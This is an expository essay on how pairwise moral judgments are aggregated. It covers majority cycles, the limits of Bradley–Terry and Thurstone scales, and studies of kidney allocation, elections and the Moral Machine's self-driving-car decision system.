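The correlation between the old and new values was 0.51. Stone describes the similarity as remarkable, but the 1927 values account for only about a quarter of the variation in the new ones. In a 1993 thesis from Massey University in New Zealand, *Scaling the perception of crime severity using Thurstone's method of paired comparisons*, 78 students and army personnel judged all 45 pairs of 10 crimes. Their ranking was similar to that of an earlier New Zealand study, and the match was closer than that between the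 new values and the 1927 ones.

A fitted scale can keep the same order across repeated experiments even if the majorities cycle, because the same population would produce the same cycle and the same fitted order each time. Comparing only the scales therefore gives little evidence about cycles.

### May's marriage partners

A classic demonstration of a group cycle used choices between marriage partners rather than moral comparisons. The mathematician Kenneth May (1954) reported the experiment in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*. People compared hypothetical partners in pairs, and the group's majorities formed a cycle. According to *Pairwise preferences in the stable marriage problem* (2018), each partner lacked exactly one of three qualities: intelligence, looks and wealth.

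Any two of these partners share one quality, so the choice between them depends on the other two qualities. Suppose A lacks wealth, B lacks looks and C lacks intelligence. A and B are both intelligent, so choosing between them means weighing A's looks against B's wealth. Similarly, B against C is intelligence against looks, and C against A is wealth against intelligence.

People can produce a cycle just by disagreeing about which qualities matter most. Someone who puts intelligence first, then looks, then wealth will rank the partners A, B, C. Someone who puts wealth first, then intelligence, then looks will rank them B, C, A. Someone who puts looks first, then wealth, then intelligence will rank them C, A, B. If three equal groups had these priorities, majorities would prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, as with Condorcet's voters.

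But disagreement was only part of the explanation in May's experiment, because a significant portion of the participants gave the same circular answers individually. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A puts looks above wealth, intelligence above looks, and wealth above intelligence. Fixed feature weights cannot produce these answers, so the person must value a quality differently depending on what the two partners have in common, or apply a different standard to each pair.

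May concluded that in many economic situations utility theory cannot reflect individuals' preferences even approximately. His experiment may therefore be more like the second group in the table at the start of this section than the first. It shows that conflicting criteria can produce a group cycle in practice, but it is much weaker evidence that consistent people will produce one.

### Kidneys and life jackets

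Freedman and colleagues asked 289 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk which of two patients with chronic kidney disease should receive a kidney. Each patient had one of eight medical profiles. According to Noothigattu and colleagues, Freedman's team pooled the answers and fitted a single Bradley–Terry model. A kidney exchange algorithm, which matches patients with donors, then used the resulting ranking to help prioritize patients.

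Eight types make only 28 pairs, so one worker could judge them all in a sitting. Those judgments would cover 56 sets of three types, of which at most 20 could be circular. Counting the circular sets would show how consistent each worker was, and the majority choices on the 28 pairs would show whether the group had a cycle.

Neither question can be answered from the fitted utilities, because responses with and without a cycle can produce the same Bradley–Terry scale. Large differences between the utilities make a cycle through all eight types less plausible, but they do not rule out a cycle among types with similar utilities.

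Noothigattu and colleagues also object to the pooling because the noise in the model is supposed to represent a single decision maker's imprecise perception of utilities. They accept that pooling is usually done for statistical accuracy, but call applying this noise model to a whole group a "leap of faith". Thurstone admitted essentially the same difficulty in 1927, though the kidney scale, unlike his, was meant to guide an algorithm.

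The life-jacket dataset that Mohsin and colleagues published in 2022 also concerns a scarce, life-saving good. Any scale fitted to such choices has the same limitation. A researcher needs the votes on each pair to find majority cycles, and each rater's own answers to find out who caused them.

### Cycles in elections

The largest search for majority cycles, Barbaro and Kurella's *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (2025), used surveys from 212 parliamentary and 41 presidential elections in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021. The 424,413 respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates from 0 to 10 by how much they liked them.

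Barbaro and Kurella turned each person's ratings into a ranking, then calculated the majority for each pair. They treated equal ratings as indifference and ranked unrated parties last. To allow for sampling error, they resampled the respondents 10,000 times in each election. They also repeated the analysis with small random changes to the ratings, which broke nearly all the ties.

No parliamentary election and only one presidential election, Peru's in 2011, lacked a Condorcet winner because of a cycle. Even for that election, about 74 per cent of the resamples had no cycle. Weighting the respondents to correct for under-represented groups of voters removed the cycle. None of the 10,000 weighted resamples had a cycle at the top, and Alejandro Toledo was the Condorcet winner in 96.7 per cent of them.

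Cycles further down were almost as rare. Across all the elections, only five of the 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates had cyclical majorities. If voters had ranked the options at random, about 700 would have.

A cycle could be unlikely even when majorities were narrow. In the Dutch election of 2017, the centre-left party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 respondents to 327, and the VVD beat the left-wing GroenLinks by 376 to 368. Reversing both results would have created a cycle, since D66 also beat GroenLinks. But the two were unlikely to reverse together, because most people who would rank GroenLinks above the VVD would also rank D66 above the VVD. The only strict ranking that favours both reversals is GroenLinks, VVD, D66, and just 50 of the 938 respondents held it.

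Barbaro and Kurella also found that 93.4 per cent of Borda winners were Condorcet winners. A Bradley–Terry fit with equal numbers of answers per pair would therefore presumably have given a different winner from the pairwise majorities in roughly one election in 15.

### Would moral majorities be as orderly?

Barbaro and Kurella think cycles are rare because political preferences largely follow ideology. People rarely rank a centre party last, so their rankings come close to the single-peaked pattern that rules out cycles. In their regression, the distance between a respondent and a party on the left–right scale explains about half of the variation in ratings.

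Accidents in which the number of lives must be weighed against youth and lawfulness have no such line. Borg's subgroups suggest that people may not share one even for a familiar question like the seriousness of crimes. In an earlier draft of their paper, Barbaro and Kurella suggest that ideology may distinguish their data from artificial data and non-political elections, where researchers find cycles more often.

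But cycles aren't necessarily likely when opinions don't fit a single line. Barbaro and Kurella also estimated how many separate dimensions lay behind the ratings, and found three in 49 per cent of elections and two in another 34 per cent. Most of these electorates therefore disagreed along more than one dimension, but their majorities still formed rankings. The same could be true of moral raters.

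The frequency of cycles also depends on the options. Parties want votes, so they have a reason to avoid positions that most people dislike. Researchers often choose options that are each better in one respect and worse in another, because those make interesting dilemmas. May's partners fit this pattern exactly. If researchers chose options without regard to conflict, they would include many easy comparisons, such as homicide against vagrancy, and would probably find fewer cycles. The electoral rate of five in 8,099 is an average over sets of parties, so it can't be used to predict the rate for sets of three options designed to conflict.

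The surveys also asked people to give each party a number instead of comparing parties in pairs. These ratings cannot be circular, even if the same person's pairwise choices would have been. This makes the surveys a clean test of whether consistent people produce majority cycles, but it excludes the circular answers that many of May's participants gave. In moral studies that ask about pairs, majority cycles can come from circular individual preferences as well as from combining consistent ones.

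The Dutch example suggests that how many people hold each of the three rankings a cycle requires is a better guide to its risk than the overall rate. If any one of those rankings is rare, consistent raters are unlikely to produce a cycle. Almost everyone presumably ranks homicide, larceny and vagrancy the same way, so the risk there is small. For the three accidents in the earlier example, each of the three rankings follows from a recognisable moral priority, and many people could plausibly hold each one.

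I would therefore expect cycles to be rare among arbitrary moral options and considerably more common among dilemmas built around three competing principles.

A complete design can test for a majority cycle in any one dilemma with relatively few raters. If opinion were split 40:30:30, as in the example, asking 300 raters all three questions would reveal the cycle more than 99 per cent of the time. It would also show how many raters gave cyclic answers individually.

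## What the fitted utility gets wrong about the raters

Each of the 100 raters who split 40:30:30 has a fixed ranking of the three options and would give the same answers tomorrow. A Bradley–Terry fit to their answers gives the options almost equal utilities. If taken as a description of the raters, this scale would wrongly suggest that they are nearly indifferent and often change their minds.

### Disagreement that looks like noise

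Now imagine 100 identical raters with no settled views. Each picks A over B with a probability of 70 per cent, B over C with 70 per cent, and C over A with 60 per cent. On average, their pooled answers match those of the 40:30:30 group, so any model fitted to the pooled data gives both groups the same utilities.

Anyone who uses the results needs to know which group produced them. A car that spares A instead of B acts against the firm convictions of 30 people in the first group. Nobody in the second group has firm convictions, and they might all agree if they had more time to think.

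Two answers from each rater would separate the groups. In the first group, only the 40 raters who care about lives prefer both A to B and B to C. In the second, 49 per cent would give both answers, since 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Repeating a question works even better, because everyone in the first group would give the same answer about A and B both times, compared with 58 per cent of the second group. If each rater judged all three pairs, a third of the second group would give circular preferences, but nobody in the first group would.

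Pooling throws this information away, although the public Moral Machine data, with their anonymous identifiers, still contain it.

Even when every rater is consistent, pairwise totals may not show how raters disagree. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) compares two populations. In one, all six rankings of three options are equally common. In the other, half the people put A first and C last, and the other half do the opposite. Every pairwise vote is a tie in both populations, although only the second has two opposing camps.

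To tell apart populations with the same pairwise totals, a researcher has to know how often each option comes first among three. Ouaguenouni and colleagues prove that two common measures of disagreement also require this information. One is the variance of an option's rank. Among 15 options, the variance is 49 for an option that half the population ranks first and half ranks last, and about 18.7 for one that is equally likely to have any rank, even though their pairwise totals can be identical.

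They also find two exceptions where pairwise totals are enough: single-peaked preferences and rankings that follow the Plackett–Luce model. Neither allows a majority cycle, so a genuine cycle in the population rules out both.

The 40:30:30 example is a special case because its three majorities add up to the largest sum that consistent raters can produce. A researcher who knew that all the raters were consistent could infer exactly these three groups in these proportions from the totals, but the totals alone are not enough to establish that the raters are consistent.

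### What one answer per person can identify

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, work out how many answers a researcher needs from each person to learn about a population. They represent each person by a list of feature weights, scaled to length one, and assume that the researcher can ask about any trade-off between the features and survey as many people as necessary.

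One answer per person is enough to find the average weights, by the same symmetry argument that applies to a Bradley–Terry fit when the comparisons cover every direction equally. The average weights also identify the option with the highest total utility, provided that weight vectors of equal length represent equal strength of feeling.

One answer per person cannot show how much the weights vary from person to person. Suppose half the people in one town always favour the young and the other half always favour the old. In a second town, half always favour passengers and half always favour pedestrians. If people choose at random when their one concern does not apply, every question splits both towns evenly, so one answer from each person would not show which town is divided over age. Yet a rule that spares the young would please half of the first town and anger the other half, while hardly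 anyone in the second would mind.

Two people with exactly opposite weights cancel out in every vote, so the totals don't show what they have in common, such as how much they care about age. Ge and colleagues prove that two answers per person solve this problem by identifying the whole distribution of weights. The proof describes the population by the averages of products of its weights. One answer per person determines the averages of products with an odd number of weights. The other averages, including those that measure spread, follow from how often the same person gives two particular answers together. The result also holds if people answer with Bradley–Terry noise. Estimating the finer details of the distribution, however, takes many more people.

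### How much people contradict themselves

Some of the variation in moral answers is noise. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured it by asking people the same questions up to 20 times. In each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, participants answered 60 questions about which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled to make the repetition harder to notice. In the larger of the two studies, each of these pairs appeared twice per session. The analysis covers the 52 people, out of 82 recruits, who answered at least 300 questions.

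Participants chose the same patient more than 99 per cent of the time on three pairs that the researchers designed to be easy. On the three controversial pairs, they departed from their own usual choice in 12 to 14 per cent of answers. Only five of the 52 participants were consistent on all six pairs.

These results make it possible to check how much of the disagreement was noise. If all participants had been identical and answered at random with the observed probabilities, each would have had a much less pronounced usual choice:

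| Controversial pair | Answers for the more popular patient | Average share of a person's answers that matched their usual choice | Expected share if all were identical and random |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 63.2% | 85.8% | about 65% |
| Second | 52.9% | 86.4% | about 60% |
| Third | 71.9% | 87.9% | about 72% |

The raters as a group were almost evenly split on the second pair, but most individual raters clearly favored one option. For this pair at least, a model that treats all variation as noise is mostly wrong, because most of the variation comes from disagreement between raters.

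Noise at this level would not hide a majority cycle. If each of the 40:30:30 raters randomly contradicted their own ranking in 14 per cent of answers, the expected majorities would fall from 70, 70 and 60 per cent to about 64, 64 and 57, and would still form a cycle. About 12 per cent of the raters would also answer the three questions in a circle, even though all of them have a ranking. A few circular answers in a complete design are therefore weak evidence that people lack a ranking.

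Boerstler and colleagues also looked for the cause of the instability. Haste does not seem to explain it, because on the controversial pairs participants took longer when they went against their usual choice (on the second pair, 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1). How close the two patients were in a participant's judgment explains more. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each participant's answers to score every patient. On the controversial pairs, choices were less stable when the participant's scores for the two patients were closer, with a correlation of 0.43 between score gap and stability. Part of this correlation may be an artifact, since the repeated answers also helped to determine the scores. Still, a random utility model predicts this pattern when one person judges the same pair many times, which is the situation Thurstone originally had in mind.

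People may also weigh the features differently from day to day. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person made the same prediction for about 80 per cent of pairs. For a simulated participant who always applied the same rules, the figure was 89 per cent, so the small number of answers per session accounts for only about half of the inconsistency.

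### Agreement that looks like strength

If 90 per cent of raters would give a kidney to the younger of two patients, Bradley–Terry puts the younger patient about 2.2 units higher. Researchers often write the same model with strengths $s = e^u$, so that

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}.$$

The younger patient's strength is then nine times the older patient's. Many different populations would give this result, so it doesn't show that people value the younger patient nine times as much. Perhaps 90 people slightly prefer the younger patient while ten strongly prefer the older one, or perhaps the 90 feel strongly and the ten barely care.

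The ratio is no easier to interpret if all the raters are alike and each chooses the younger patient 90 per cent of the time. The model measures utility in units of noise, so the gap in utility between the two patients depends on how carefully people answer as well as on what they value. If the same people answered more carefully and chose the younger patient 99 per cent of the time, the ratio would rise from 9 to 99 without any change in their values.

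Such ratios quickly become absurd in Boerstler and colleagues' easy pairs. In one, 99.7 per cent of answers favoured a patient who would gain 20 years of life instead of 10, was less obese, had an elderly dependant and would be able to work, which implies a strength ratio of about 330 to 1. In another, the share was 99.2 per cent, which implies about 124 to 1, so half a percentage point more agreement makes the ratio over two and a half times as large.

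An option can win the vote but have less total support when strength of preference is counted. In the example with 100 raters, C beats A in the vote, but A has more total support if one level on any attribute means the same to everyone.

A small utility gap can mean that people don't care or that they are evenly split between strong opposing preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that one comparison per person cannot distinguish these cases, and suggests that response times may carry some of the missing information. The slow, unstable answers in the kidney study fit this idea, since people seem to take longer when the options are close. But someone might also hesitate because a great deal is at stake on both sides, so response time alone would not separate a weak preference from a painful choice.

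A more direct approach is to ask people whether they strongly prefer one option. In Ge and colleagues' model, one such question per person identifies the whole distribution of weights, for almost any definition of "strongly", provided everyone means the same thing by it. Nobody seems to have compared fitted utility gaps in a moral experiment with a separate measure of how strongly the same raters feel, so how much the two differ in practice is unknown.

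### A scale that describes none of the raters

The fitted scale also need not represent any rater's opinion, even a typical rater's. The fit to the 40:30:30 group implies a rater who would choose A over B 53 per cent of the time and A over C 57 per cent. But every rater in the group would choose A over B either always or never.

The fitted order, A, B, C, is the ranking of the 40 raters who care about lives. Each of the other 60 agrees with it on only one pair out of three, so the fitted order matches 180 of the 300 answers, or 60 per cent. A researcher who saw only this figure might blame unreliable raters, but a separate scale for each group would predict every answer.

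The scale also doesn't describe an average person in any useful sense. A person with the group's mean weights would rank the options A, B, C by balancing three concerns against each other. Each actual rater has only one concern, so none of the 100 could justify the fitted scale if the car's designers asked.

### Raters who decide by rules

A separate scale for each rater avoids that problem, but it may still misdescribe how the rater decides. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) builds on interviews in which people explained their kidney decisions. Some participants used thresholds, for example considering only whether a patient had any dependants and ignoring how many. Others used *tallying*, which means counting the features that favour each patient and choosing the patient with more.

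Cousins and colleagues therefore model a decision in two stages. The person first edits each feature, for instance by reducing the number of dependants to yes or no, or by ignoring the feature. The person then combines the edited features to choose a patient, by tallying, by relying on the most important feature, or by a weighted sum with Bradley–Terry noise.

An ordinary weighted sum would misrepresent a rater who uses a threshold. Suppose a rater always favours a patient with dependants over one without, but doesn't care whether a patient has one dependant or two. A weighted sum gives each dependant the same value, so it would wrongly predict that the rater prefers a patient with two dependants to a patient with one.

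A more serious consequence of tallying is that a single rater can have circular preferences. In the running example, A beats B on lives and youth, B beats C on lives and lawfulness, and C beats A on youth and lawfulness. A rater who counts attributes therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each time by two attributes to one, as in a majority cycle among three voters.

Cousins and colleagues also list conditions that an ideal model of choice should satisfy. Tallying violates one of them, that the probabilities for A against B and for B against C determine the probability for A against C. An option D that is best on every attribute beats A, A beats B, and D beats B. But A loses to C even though A beats B and B beats C.

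In tests on kidney decisions, the two-stage models predicted choices at least as well as earlier models. If models with such different mechanisms can be about equally accurate, accurate prediction is weak evidence that a rater adds up weighted features.

### Raters with several priorities

A forced choice can also hide conflict within a person. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models someone with several priorities, such as saving the most people, protecting their family and treating groups fairly. Each priority corresponds to a ranking of *decision rules*, which specify what to do in every possible case. Each priority also has a weight $\omega_j$, and the weights add up to 1.

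For a question about options $y$ and $y'$, let $\Delta_j$ be the amount by which priority $j$ favours $y$. The model adds up the evidence for the two sides separately:

$$s^+ = \sum_j \omega_j \max(\Delta_j, 0), \qquad s^- = \sum_j \omega_j \max(-\Delta_j, 0).$$

The sum $r = s^+ + s^-$ measures how much is at stake for the person, and the difference $\kappa = s^+ - s^-$ measures how clearly the evidence favours $y$. If $r < \tau_r$, the person is indifferent. If $r \ge \tau_r$ but $|\kappa| < \tau_\kappa r$, the person is in conflict. Otherwise they have a preference.

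With the levels in the running example rescaled to run from 0 to 1, option A is half a unit better than B on lives and on youth, and B is one unit better on lawfulness. For a rater who weights these three attributes equally, the evidence for each option is therefore one third, which makes $r$ two thirds and $\kappa$ zero. The other two pairs work out the same way, so this rater is torn over all three accidents. A rater deciding whether a trolley should hit a plastic bag or an old sandwich also has a $\kappa$ of zero, but with nothing at stake. Bradley–Terry would give a utility gap of zero both for A and B and for the bag and the sandwich.

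If this torn rater has to answer and settles each question by tallying, the answers form a cycle. It would then be a mistake to treat each answer as a firm preference.

Flanigan and Si prove that their model reduces to Bradley–Terry under two conditions. Both thresholds must be zero, so that the person always leans one way, however slightly, and every priority must be *perfectly separable*, meaning that its verdict on one case does not depend on what the rule does in other cases. $\kappa$ is then the difference between two scores, one for each option, and the probability of choosing $y$ is a logistic function of $\kappa$. Normally distributed noise gives Thurstone–Mosteller instead.

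Under these conditions, if 100 identical raters each give weights of 0.4 to lives, 0.3 to youth and 0.3 to lawfulness, $\kappa$ is 0.05 for A over B, 0.05 for B over C and 0.1 for A over C. With a suitable amount of noise, their fitted utilities exactly match those of the 40:30:30 group. So the same scale can come from people who each balance three concerns or from people who each care about only one.

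### Priorities that single questions cannot capture

Fairness often violates separability. In one of Flanigan and Si's examples, a rule has to assign two equally valuable goods, each to one of two recipients. Someone who wants an equal outcome can't say who should get the first good without knowing who gets the second. Averaging over the rule's possible assignments of the second good cancels out the evidence for the two recipients, so local comparisons do not reveal this person's priority on equality.

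Suppose this person puts 90 per cent of their weight on equality and 10 per cent on helping a relative, who is one of the recipients. Their answers show only the preference for family, and the rule that scores best on the fitted scale gives both goods to the relative. On the person's own utility scale, that rule scores 0.1, while giving one good to each recipient scores 0.95.

The Moral Machine's questions have the same limitation. A rater may accept that a car should spare the young in any single accident but object to a rule under which the elderly always die. They cannot express this objection when judging one accident at a time. Flanigan and Si add that such priorities can sometimes make a person's choices circular, even though each priority ranks whole rules consistently.

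### What people do when they can decline to choose

Flanigan and Si searched 20 interviews from an earlier kidney study for signs of conflict, such as hedging, going back and forth, and discomfort. Each interview covered three comparisons. Eighteen of the 20 participants showed at least one sign, and eight showed signs on at least two of the three comparisons. One explained a choice and then said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." People also commonly hedge and correct themselves when thinking aloud, so the count of 18 probably overstates how many were torn.

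*Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on indecision in which two groups answered 15 questions about who should get a kidney. The 60 people in one group had to choose a patient, while the 62 in the other could also ask to "flip a coin".

| Group | Votes for the more popular patient | Votes for the other patient | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 751 | 149 | – |
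| Could flip a coin | 581 | 74 | 275 |

People who were allowed to flip a coin did so for 30 per cent of their answers. If they did this only when the patients seemed equally deserving, splitting the coin flips evenly between the two patients should reproduce the votes of the group that had to choose. But the even split gives the more popular patient 77 per cent of the votes, compared with 83 per cent in that group. Dropping the coin flips gives 89 per cent, which is too high. McElfresh and colleagues rejected both assumptions (p < 0.01), although pooling the votes treats each person's 15 answers as independent, which makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

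The forced-choice result lies between the two. If the groups were otherwise alike, a forced choice would have turned about 71 per cent of the coin flips into votes for the more popular patient. Many people who asked for a coin therefore seem to have leaned one way but preferred not to decide.

McElfresh and colleagues describe several possible reasons why a rater may be undecided between two options. The options may be too similar, both may be bad or both good, or each may be better in some respect. A utility gap close to zero represents only the first reason.

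Forcing people to answer could also change which option wins. In a hypothetical survey that McElfresh and colleagues describe, X beats Y by 10 votes to 6 when everyone must choose. When the same people can abstain, Y leads by 5 to 4, with seven undecided. The narrowest majority in a cycle could reverse in the same way, so some cycles may appear only when people must choose, or only when they can abstain.

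### What forced answers cost a learning algorithm

Flanigan and Si used simulations to estimate how much conflict distorts the fitted weights. Each simulated person had random weights on five features and judged pairs of candidates. A learning algorithm that assumed Bradley–Terry chose the most informative questions. They set both thresholds to 0.25 and varied what people did when they were indifferent or in conflict. Some tossed a coin, some followed their most important priority that favoured one side, and some chose the candidate most like themselves. They repeated each test with 40 sets of weights.

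When people followed the Bradley–Terry model even while undecided, the algorithm recovered their weights almost perfectly. Under the other three behaviours, the error in the weights was between 14 and 24 per cent of the largest possible error. When people relied on their most important priority, the algorithm gave it too much weight in 38 of the 40 runs, by 0.13 on average.

| What undecided people did | Average loss from decisions | Worst possible loss |
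|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed their most important priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Chose the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average loss is expressed as a share of the typical difference in utility between the best and worst candidates, and the worst loss as a share of the largest such difference. The fitted weights led to good decisions in most cases, even though they misdescribed the person. This is reassuring for someone who only wants decent choices on average, but less so for a researcher who publishes the weights as a finding about what people value, or for anyone affected by one of the worst cases.

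Letting the simulated people report indecision made the estimated weights considerably more accurate. With both thresholds at 0.4, the total error in the weights was 0.014 after 100 questions, compared with 0.16 when people had to choose and answered exactly as Bradley–Terry assumes. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might use the extra option to avoid effort, which the simulated people never did.

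### If every rater were consistent

There is also good evidence that individual moral judgments can be orderly. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, gave people a dilemma about how to end a war. Bombing civilians would bring an earlier surrender and save a larger number of soldiers. In one version, six million soldiers would die if all the civilians were spared, and every four civilians killed would save about six soldiers. Participants could choose either extreme or a compromise. They judged 21 scenarios, which varied the number of soldiers at risk and the number saved per civilian killed.

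Many participants compromised, and their judgments satisfied the *Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference*, a strict test of rational choice. Someone who picks $x$ when $y$ is available breaks the axiom if, in another scenario, they pick $y$ when they could have had $x$ and saved additional lives. The axiom also forbids longer cycles of such choices. People who satisfy it choose as if they were maximising a utility function, which Guzmán and colleagues call a rightness function.

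This counts against the idea that people facing moral conflict just guess or switch between principles. It does not contradict the kidney study, because someone could judge consistently on one day and weigh things a little differently on the next. Guzmán and colleagues suggest that the mind builds a new rightness function for each situation. Their dilemma also involved only two goods, the lives of civilians and of soldiers, so it did not test the three-way conflict that produced circular answers in May's experiment.

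However, the usual formula doesn't fit people who prefer a compromise. If utility is a weighted sum of civilians spared and soldiers saved, and each civilian killed saves the same number of soldiers, one of the two extremes is always best unless all the options tie. These people do have a utility function, but it isn't a weighted sum, and a forced choice between the extremes would hide that.

If every rater were perfectly consistent and never changed their mind, no one would give circular or unstable answers. But the model would confuse disagreement with noise even more, because all the variation in the answers would be disagreement and the model would treat all of it as noise. Ouaguenouni and colleagues' two populations consist entirely of consistent people, and we still cannot tell them apart from the pairwise totals.

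Perfectly consistent answers would not reveal strength of preference either. If a rater always prefers A to B, the Bradley–Terry fit to that rater's answers has no finite solution, just as when all raters agree on a ranking. Penalizing large utilities makes the gaps finite, but their size then depends partly on the penalty and the number of answers. A perfectly consistent rater's answers give an order and, with enough different options, the ratios between feature weights, but not how much the rater cares overall.

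Even if each rater answered consistently, the pooled scale would describe none of them unless they also agreed with each other. Consistent answers can also hide a rater's inner conflict. Someone who always decides by the number of lives may find every such choice agonising, yet give the same answers as someone who cares about nothing else.

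## Decision systems built from moral comparisons, and how they were tested

Noothigattu and colleagues wanted to turn the Moral Machine's answers into a system that could choose for a self-driving car. They fitted a separate model for each of 1.3 million people, which kept the information about disagreement that fitting one scale to the pooled data would have discarded. They then lost that information by averaging the models into one.

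### From 1.3 million models to one

The system has four steps. The first step collects the comparisons and describes each outcome with 23 numbers: whether the group is in the car or on the road, its legal status, the number of characters of each of the 20 types, and the total number of characters.

The second step fits a Thurstone–Mosteller model to each person's answers. An outcome's utility is a weighted sum of its 23 numbers, so the model for person $i$ is a list of 23 weights, $\beta_i$. The third step averages these lists over all $N$ people:

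$$\bar\beta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \beta_i.$$

In the fourth step, a car facing an accident computes $\bar\beta \cdot x$ for each outcome $x$ that is still possible and chooses the outcome with the highest value. Noothigattu and colleagues intend this only for cases where there is no technical solution and the law does not determine the choice.

The system averages people's models because a car with a split second to act cannot consult 1.3 million of them. Ideally, the summary model would reproduce the mixture of rankings found in the population. Noothigattu and colleagues saw no straightforward way to compute such a model, so they looked for the one whose utilities come closest to the average of everyone's utilities, and proved that averaging the weights produces it. These two aims are quite different when people disagree. The mixture of rankings among the 100 raters contains a cycle,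 which their average utilities cannot reproduce because they always form a ranking.

Suppose the second step has recovered those raters' weights correctly, as 1 on the attribute they care about and 0 on the others. The averages are 0.4 for lives, 0.3 for youth and 0.3 for lawfulness, which give these scores:

- A: 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.1
- B: 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.0
- C: 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.9

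The car chooses A, although 60 per cent of the raters prefer C to A. If all three options are available, this is easy to defend, because a majority will object to any choice and the majority against A is the smallest. But a car will often have only two options. If they are A and C, the system still chooses A, even though there is no cycle to resolve and a clear majority prefers C.

### Why every voting rule accepts the same winner

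Different voting rules can pick different winners from the same votes, so anyone who automates a vote has to defend the choice of rule. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that their system avoids this problem. Their theorem covers every rule that ignores who cast which vote, treats all options alike (*neutrality*) and never makes a winner lose because some voters moved it up (a version of *monotonicity* for voting rules). These rules include plurality voting (which counts first places), the Borda count and Copeland's rule (which counts majority wins). Given the summary model, the option with the highest utility wins under every rule the theorem covers, though it may tie with others.

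The proof relies on a relation called *swap-dominance*. Option A swap-dominates option B if every ranking with A above B is at least as common as the same ranking with A and B exchanged. The summary model for the 100 raters has utilities of 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9. With Thurstone–Mosteller noise, it implies the following shares:

| A above B | Share | A and B exchanged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 20.9% | B, A, C | 18.5% |
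| A, C, B | 18.5% | B, C, A | 14.6% |
| C, A, B | 14.6% | C, B, A | 13.0% |

The share on the left is larger in every row, so A swap-dominates B. This always happens when A has the higher utility. The noise on both options has the same distribution, so A's draw is more likely to be higher than B's, whatever the draws for the other options are.

Suppose some rule chose B and rejected A. In each row, we change the rankings of the surplus voters in the left column by moving B up to just below A, then moving A down to where B used to be. The first move cannot make B lose and the second cannot make A win, so the rule must still choose B and reject A. But the two columns have now traded shares, so A and B have traded places in the vote. A rule that treats options alike would have to choose A, which is a contradiction.

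Of the six rankings in the table, the real raters hold only three: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. The summary model implies an electorate with all six, in which half the members have a ranking that no real rater holds. In that electorate, 54 per cent prefer A to B, 54 per cent prefer B to C and 58 per cent prefer A to C.

Because the summary model assigns each option a single utility, it removes any cycle before the vote. The theorem makes the winner easy to compute, but it does not mean that these rules would agree if the raters voted. With only A and C on the ballot, plurality, Borda and Copeland are all equivalent to a majority vote. They choose A if the votes come from the summary model and C if they come from the raters.

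Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that a mixture of several models might be a more accurate summary. Three models would be enough to preserve the cycle in the example. They point out that their theorem would not apply to a mixture, so the designer would have to choose a voting rule.

### What the accuracy figures measure

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the averaging step on 3,000 sets of outcomes. The averaged model chose the expected winner 98.2 per cent of the time when each set had two options, and 95.1 per cent of the time when each had ten.

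The researchers determined the expected winner by a vote among the fitted models. They repeatedly picked a person at random and drew a ranking from that person's model, then applied the Borda count to all the rankings. They acknowledge that they could not use the winner among the actual voters, because nobody knows which option 1.3 million people would choose. If the individual models misrepresent people, the error is present on both sides of the comparison and does not affect the accuracy figure.

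With three or more options, the test can also miss a cycle. A Borda count of the 100 raters' rankings gives A 110 points, B 100 and C 90. The averaged model also chooses A, so the test would record a success.

A Borda count between two options is a majority vote, so the figure for two options means that the averaged weights went against the majority of the fitted models in about 1.8 per cent of pairs. This puts a rough limit on how common majority cycles are among the models. The averaged weights always produce a ranking, so they must disagree with the majority on at least one of the three pairs in any cycle. If the test drew its outcomes independently, at most about 5.4 per cent of random sets of three outcomes can have a majority cycle.

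That limit applies to fitted models and to outcomes sampled without regard to conflict. Cycles could still be frequent among the few sets of outcomes in which lives, youth and lawfulness conflict.

Noothigattu and colleagues also ran simulations with artificial voters whose true weights they knew. In the basic version, 20 voters had ten weights each and the system chose among five options. A Borda count among the learned models gave the same winner as one among the true models in 84.3 per cent of cases with 30 comparisons per voter, and in 92.4 per cent with 100. Doubling the number of weights per voter lowered these rates to 74.6 and 88.2 per cent.

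To test the averaging separately, they averaged the true weights and again compared the winner with the Borda count winner. Agreement rose to 93.9 per cent as the number of voters increased. However, they drew all the voters' weights from a normal distribution, which is symmetrical, so a large population drawn from it will almost never have a majority cycle. The simulations therefore do not show how well averaging works for a population that has one.

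### Fourteen answers for 23 weights

Noothigattu and colleagues concede that about 14 answers per person may be too few for truly accurate models. Part of the difficulty is that an outcome has 22 independent features, not counting the total number of characters, which is the sum of the 20 character counts. Unless someone's 14 questions overlap heavily, many different sets of weights will reproduce all 14 answers.

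Maximum likelihood then has no finite solution, just as for a perfectly consistent rater, so the size of the fitted weights depends on when the computation stops or on a penalty the analyst adds. This affects the average because a person whose weights are twice as large has twice the influence on it.

Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise from careless answers to cancel out in the later steps. This is reasonable for independent errors, which shrink when averaged over a million people. But averaging does not remove an error that affects everyone in the same direction, or one that gives some kinds of people more weight than others.

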